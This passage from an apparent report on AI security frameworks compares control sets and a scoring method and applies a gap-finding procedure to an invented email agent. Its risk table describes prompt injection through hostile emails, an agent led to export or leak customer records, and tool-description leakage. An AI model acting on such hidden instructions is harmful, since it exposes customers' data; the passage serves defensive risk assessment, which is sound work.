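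Companies are also likely to duplicate evidence, because the main AI management documents overlap so much. A company that follows the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU AI Act may have to describe the same risk assessment in three formats. The problem also persists in ordinary cybersecurity. Several experts GAO consulted for its *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) named fragmented regulation as a challenge, and the report lists harmonised requirements among its 16 policy options.

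Conflicting parameters are probably a smaller problem for now, because AI frameworks set few numbers. The AI RMF's vague call for regular tracking, for example, can't contradict a standard that requires monthly checks. Such vagueness causes problems of its own, as Stevens and colleagues found with terms such as "when feasible". Conflicts may come later, when regulators and standards bodies start to set test intervals and retention periods. The AI Act already sets retention periods for some logs.

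Audits of AI systems go out of date faster than audits of older systems. A firewall normally follows the same rules in June as it did in January unless someone changes them, but the email agent may behave differently because the model's provider updated it or a customer phrased something in a new way. An annual audit can still confirm that the company has an owner for each control, but a test result from January is weak evidence of how the agent behaves in June.

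AI standards are also new. Stevens and colleagues found 46 issues in a version of the payment-card standard that followed 12 years of revisions, while ISO/IEC 42001 is still in its first edition. Later editions will probably fix faults that nobody has reported yet, and companies could fall behind each time the standard changes.

Finally, organisations had strong reasons to treat the older standards as checklists. Grid operators faced fines of up to $1 million a day, and Stevens and colleagues report that some organisations did their security maintenance only when an audit was near. Most AI frameworks are voluntary, so organisations have less reason to treat them as checklists but can also more easily do nothing. At the Department of Agriculture, even a binding rule from 2014 had little effect on 73 of 82 AI uses, so another framework would have added to the requirements the department failed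 to meet.

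## Combined control sets and how to check them for gaps

A company can adopt a single control set that combines several frameworks instead of adding another one. The Cloud Security Alliance has published such a set, and NIST is adapting its older security documents to AI. Researchers have also tried scoring a system's controls from the system's own files. Each approach deals with only some of the five types of gap, so a company still needs its own way to find the others.

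### The AI Controls Matrix

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) released the AI Controls Matrix in July 2025 with 243 controls in 18 domains. Version 1.1, from June 2026, has 247. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) emphasizes the accompanying assessment, audit and mapping materials more than the extra controls. The matrix contains everything in the Alliance's older matrix for cloud services and adds a domain on model security, whose 13 controls address threats such as poisoned models and prompt injection.

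The spreadsheet gives each control's type and owner, the relevant stages of a system's life and the threats the control addresses. *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026) lists guidelines for four kinds of provider and for AI customers. The company with the email agent is an AI customer of the firms whose services it rents. If its IT department built the agent, the company is also the application provider and needs both sets of guidelines. The company cannot learn from either set whether its sales or IT department should check the agent's permissions.

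A company can assess itself with a 320-question form and submit the result to a public registry, or have an outside auditor certify it. The Alliance also rated how well five other frameworks cover the matrix's 247 controls:

| Framework | No gap | Partial gap | Full gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC4, the German cybersecurity agency's criteria for AI cloud services | 210 | 34 | 3 |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 145 | 97 | 5 |
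| AIUC-1 | 70 | 73 | 104 |
| EU AI Act | 50 | 112 | 85 |
| NIST's AI RMF and generative AI profile | 18 | 119 | 110 |

These ratings show only how well the other framework covers the matrix's controls. A "full gap" means that the other framework has nothing to match a control. The ratings don't count its requirements that the matrix lacks. A framework with 1,000 requirements could match all 247 controls and score "no gap" throughout, even if the matrix covered only a quarter of those requirements. A company that has adopted the matrix therefore can't use the table to show that it meets ISO/IEC 42001.

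A full gap isn't always a fault. Bregkou explains that 97 of AIUC-1's 104 full gaps concern matters such as physical security, which the standard deliberately leaves to others. The remaining seven include a specific control for prompt injection.

### NIST's overlays and Cyber AI Profile

An overlay adapts a general control list to one kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* lists five planned uses: generative AI, predictive AI, single agents, groups of agents, and AI development. NIST renamed the project in October 2026, after an executive order directed federal agencies to use the term "Super Intelligence".

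In January, NIST (2026) published an outline of the overlay for predictive AI, which covers systems that forecast things such as machine failures. It described three steps for building an overlay:

1. Match the attacks and defences in NIST's 2025 attack taxonomy to SP 800-53 controls.
2. Identify the controls that an organisation should already have, because they belong to NIST's standard set for systems of moderate impact.
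3. Tailor the controls to the particular use.

For AC-6, the least-privilege control, the outline advises giving models and data pipelines, as well as people, only the access they need. The outline summarises 11 sample controls, adding explanation to all of them and a suggested setting to one, but it doesn't change any of the requirements. The overlay would therefore mainly help engineers apply existing controls, although NIST also asked for suggestions of new ones.

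Each entry would name the attacks the control addresses, which should make it harder to match a control to the wrong risk. But an overlay may include an extension of a control without the basic control, on the assumption that the organisation already has it. A company that followed the overlay alone could miss the basic control. NIST has said it will reconsider its assumption about the standard set.

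NIST planned to release the first two volumes as drafts by June 2026, cover agents in the last volume, and finish the series in 2027. On 20 October, the January outline was still the newest item on its project page, so the example company has no overlay for its email agent yet. The planned overlays also rely on the 2025 taxonomy. If NIST doesn't switch to the new edition, which focuses on agents, the overlay for agents will have a version gap from the start.

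*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to AI. It covers securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attacks that use AI. For each outcome in the framework, it gives a priority and explains how AI affects the work.

NIST received more than 1,400 comments, many about who should do what. In its *Discussion Essay* (2026), NIST favours linking each outcome to roles such as AI developer, deployer or end user. A company could then show an auditor that "someone is responsible for every cybersecurity activity". But NIST also worried that this would add needless complexity, because roles differ so much between organisations. The proposed roles are too broad to reveal an ownership gap between the sales and IT departments, since both could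 count as deployers.

The essay also proposes minimum contents for an AI bill of materials, a record of an AI system's parts. One item is evidence that lets an auditor confirm which model is running. If model providers agreed to supply it, this evidence could help with the risk that Zhou and colleagues found missing from seven groups of frameworks.

NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, which uses the new name, gives the draft's status as "Reviewing Comments". NIST hasn't settled roles elsewhere either. In November, its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) listed the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users among the subjects that need more work.

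### Scoring a system from its own files

A questionnaire records what a company says about its controls. Huang, Halak and Kang (2026), in *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework*, instead start from files that engineers produce in their normal work, such as configuration files, scan reports and logs. Their method, published in October 2026, has three steps:

1. An assessor looks in specified files for evidence of each control and scores it from 0 to 3. For limits on requests, 0 means no limit and 3 means a limit that adapts to use. Missing evidence scores 0.
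2. Software combines these scores into a strength for each defence in MITRE ATLAS.
3. The software rates how feasible each ATLAS attack is, also from 0 to 3. The rating is 3 if any core defence against the attack has a strength of 0.

Each defence can have mandatory controls and alternative controls:

strength = min(lowest mandatory score, highest alternative score)

If the mandatory controls score 3 and 1, and the alternatives score 0 and 2, the defence's strength is min(1, 2) = 1. One weak mandatory control therefore limits the whole defence, however good the others are.

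Huang and colleagues used an automated solver to check the logic of the rules, and all 302 checks passed. Among other things, the checks prove that strengthening a control never makes an attack look more feasible. They don't show whether the right controls are linked to each defence.

The researchers then assessed five open-source AI projects against 54 attacks. The full method has 62 controls, but they used only the 15 for which public code could contain evidence. They first calculated the effect of raising up to eight of these controls to the top score in each project. A summary index of risk fell by 7% to 18%, but 19 to 43 of the 54 attacks still had the highest rating, depending on the project. They also made real changes to copies of two projects, adding a bill of materials and automatic code scanning. This lowered the rating of just one attack in each copy, by one level. These small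 effects are a good sign, because two general improvements shouldn't make up for missing defences against particular attacks.

The evidence was weaker than the method's description suggests. For 10 of the 15 controls, the only files permitted as evidence were documentation, such as a project's "README" introduction. A project that described login checks in its documentation might get credit for them even if they didn't work, which is the same weakness that questionnaires have.

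A second assessor rescored two of the projects and matched the first assessor's score in 18 of 30 cases. Huang and colleagues point out that 11 of the 12 disagreements were by only one level. However, seven were about whether a control deserved a zero, and a zero can be enough to give an attack the highest rating. In the largest disagreement, one assessor scored a project's vulnerability scanning 0 and the other scored it 2.

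### What these remedies leave open

| Remedy | Gaps it can close or reduce | Gaps it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| AI Controls Matrix | Omission and mapping gaps; ownership gaps between companies | Boundary and version gaps; ownership gaps between departments |
| NIST's overlays, once finished | Omission gaps; some mapping gaps | Boundary, ownership and version gaps |
| Cyber AI Profile, once finished | Omission gaps; some ownership gaps, if NIST adds roles | Mapping, boundary and version gaps |
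| Rule-based method | Mapping and version gaps | Omission, boundary and ownership gaps |

The matrix reduces mapping gaps because a company that works from one list needs fewer crosswalks. The rule-based method reduces them by grading controls, so a weak control doesn't count as full protection. It can also reduce version gaps because its software can rebuild the rules from a new release of ATLAS, though someone still has to start the rebuild. The published tests used a release from November 2025.

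None of the four reliably closes boundary gaps, because each addresses controls or attacks one at a time. Dhiman's proposed taxonomy has the same limitation.

### A procedure for finding the gaps

The following procedure combines NIST's way of recording relations between documents with the tracing of attack paths that Van hamme and colleagues used on OpenClaw:

1. **List the risks.** Draw where data enters the system, where it goes and who can change it. Write down what could go wrong at each point before opening any framework.
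2. **Map each risk to the frameworks.** Record the closest item, its edition, and whether it addresses all of the risk or only part.
3. **Assign a control and an owner.** Name a specific control and one accountable person for each risk.
4. **Trace attack paths.** Start from a harm, such as leaked records, and work backwards through every layer an attacker could use.
5. **Test the controls.** Try each one alone, then attack the complete system.
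6. **Repeat.** Review the affected rows when a framework, model, tool, supplier or permission changes.

Listing risks first stops the team from considering only those that fit a framework's headings. The team will still miss attacks it has never heard of, so in step 2 it should also read the threat catalogues and add any relevant attacks to the list. Step 6 matches NIST's advice, drawn from Vassilev's proof, to keep monitoring and updating AI systems.

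### The procedure applied to the email agent

In this invented example, the company uses the OWASP lists, the AI RMF, MAESTRO and SP 800-53. In the second column, "all" means the item would deal with the whole risk if the company applied it fully, and "part" means it would deal with only some of it.

| Risk | Closest framework item | Specific control | Owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Hostile email makes the agent export the customer list | SP 800-53, least privilege: all | No permission to export | IT manager | Passed |
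| 2. Flood of emails runs up the model bill | OWASP 2026, unbounded consumption: all | Daily spending cap | IT manager | Passed |
| 3. Outside firm changes an approved tool's description | OWASP 2026, supply chain: part | Block on changed descriptions | Security engineer | Passed |
| 4. Staff can't trace a wrong change to a record | SP 800-53, event logging: all | Log of every tool call | IT manager | Passed |
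| 5. Thief uses a login token stolen from a tool server | SP 800-53, management of passwords and keys: part | Logins only from known addresses | Security engineer | Not tested |
| 6. Agent reads a customer's record and emails it to a stranger | OWASP 2026, sensitive information disclosure: all | Access checks in the database and mail system | IT manager | Each check passed, but the full attack worked: **boundary gap** |
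| 7. Hidden instructions in an email reach the model | OWASP 2026, prompt injection: all | Filter for hidden text | None; company and mail provider each expect the other to run it | Not tested: **ownership gap** |
| 8. Hostile email makes the agent change a customer's contact details | SP 800-53, least privilege: part, though a crosswalk marks it as a full match | None | None | **Mapping gap** |
| 9. Agent reveals its tool descriptions | OWASP 2025, system prompt leakage: part; the 2026 edition covers all of it | None; the old filter protects only the operator's instructions | None | **Version gap** |
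| 10. Provider replaces the model that the company tested | None | None | None | **Omission gap** |

The totals fall at each step:

| Measure | Risks | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Paper coverage | 1–9 | 9 of 10 |
| Specific control | 1–7 | 7 of 10 |
| Specific control with a named owner | 1–6 | 6 of 10 |
| Tested the control | 1–4 and 6 | 5 of 10 |
| Control passed, with a named owner | 1–4 | 4 of 10 |

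The company has shown operating coverage of at least 4 out of 10, which would be 5 if the login restriction for risk 5 turned out to work. Coverage would have been 9 out of 10 under a tick-box crosswalk.

The two most serious gaps need to be fixed together. To close the boundary gap, the company could let the agent send records only to the email address already on a customer's file. But an attacker could use risk 8 to put a new address on the file, then ask for the record. The company would also have to confirm any change to contact details with the customer, through the old address or by phone. Checking each fix separately could miss this, so the procedure traces whole attack paths.

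The other repairs are simpler:

- **Ownership gap:** the security engineer takes charge of the filter, or the mail provider agrees in its contract to run it.
- **Version gap:** an engineer extends the filter to tool descriptions and updates the register to the 2026 list.
- **Omission gap:** the company sends the model the same test questions every week and looks for changes in the answers.

None of these repairs requires another framework. The example includes one gap of each type by design, so the proportions mean little. But a real company could use the same table to see whether it needs more guidance or hasn't yet acted on the guidance it has.

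### Objections to a combined set

A combined set can inherit omissions from its sources. If none of five documents includes a control for checking that a customer is getting the right model, merging them won't add one. The people merging them can add it, as the Alliance did with its AI-specific controls, but only if they think of it. A company can also find such omissions by listing the risks in its own data flows.

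Size is a more practical problem. If testing one control takes two hours, testing all 247 in the matrix every quarter takes 1,976 hours a year, about one full-time job. Bregkou tells companies to choose only the controls that suit their role and systems. That makes the work manageable, but a company could drop a control it needs. Recording which risk each control addresses would make this mistake easier to spot.

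Combined sets also go out of date. Almost a year passed between the first two versions of the matrix, but MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly. The matrix maps to the version of AIUC-1 from the second quarter of 2026, so a company would need to check the mapping against any later version of AIUC-1.

The most serious objection to combining frameworks is that one well-run framework may protect a company better than four half-applied ones, because the extra work can leave fewer risks covered by working controls. Suppose one framework covers 60 of 100 risks on paper and four together cover 95. If the company would turn 80% of the single framework's guidance into working controls with owners, it would cover 48 risks in practice. The four frameworks would cover more only if the company implemented more than about 51% of their combined guidance.

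These numbers are invented too, but they support the sensible compromise of running one control list every day and using the other frameworks mainly to look for missing risks. A company whose customers or regulators demand several frameworks can't always do this, but it can keep one register of risks, controls and owners and produce each report from it.

### Evidence from before and after adoption

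None of the publications on these remedies compares security incidents before and after organisations adopted them. That comparison isn't possible yet for NIST's overlays or its profile, because neither is finished. Huang and colleagues do compare projects before and after changes, but they measure the effect with their own scores. The scores are evidence that the rules respond to better controls, but they don't measure whether attackers succeed less often.

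A study could test whether adopting a combined set helps by running the same end-to-end attacks on the agents of many companies, once before a randomly chosen half adopt a set and again six months later. Counting incidents at one company would tell us little, because serious ones are rare. The study should also record how many hours each company spent on the work, since a company that spent those hours fixing its agent instead might have improved just as much.
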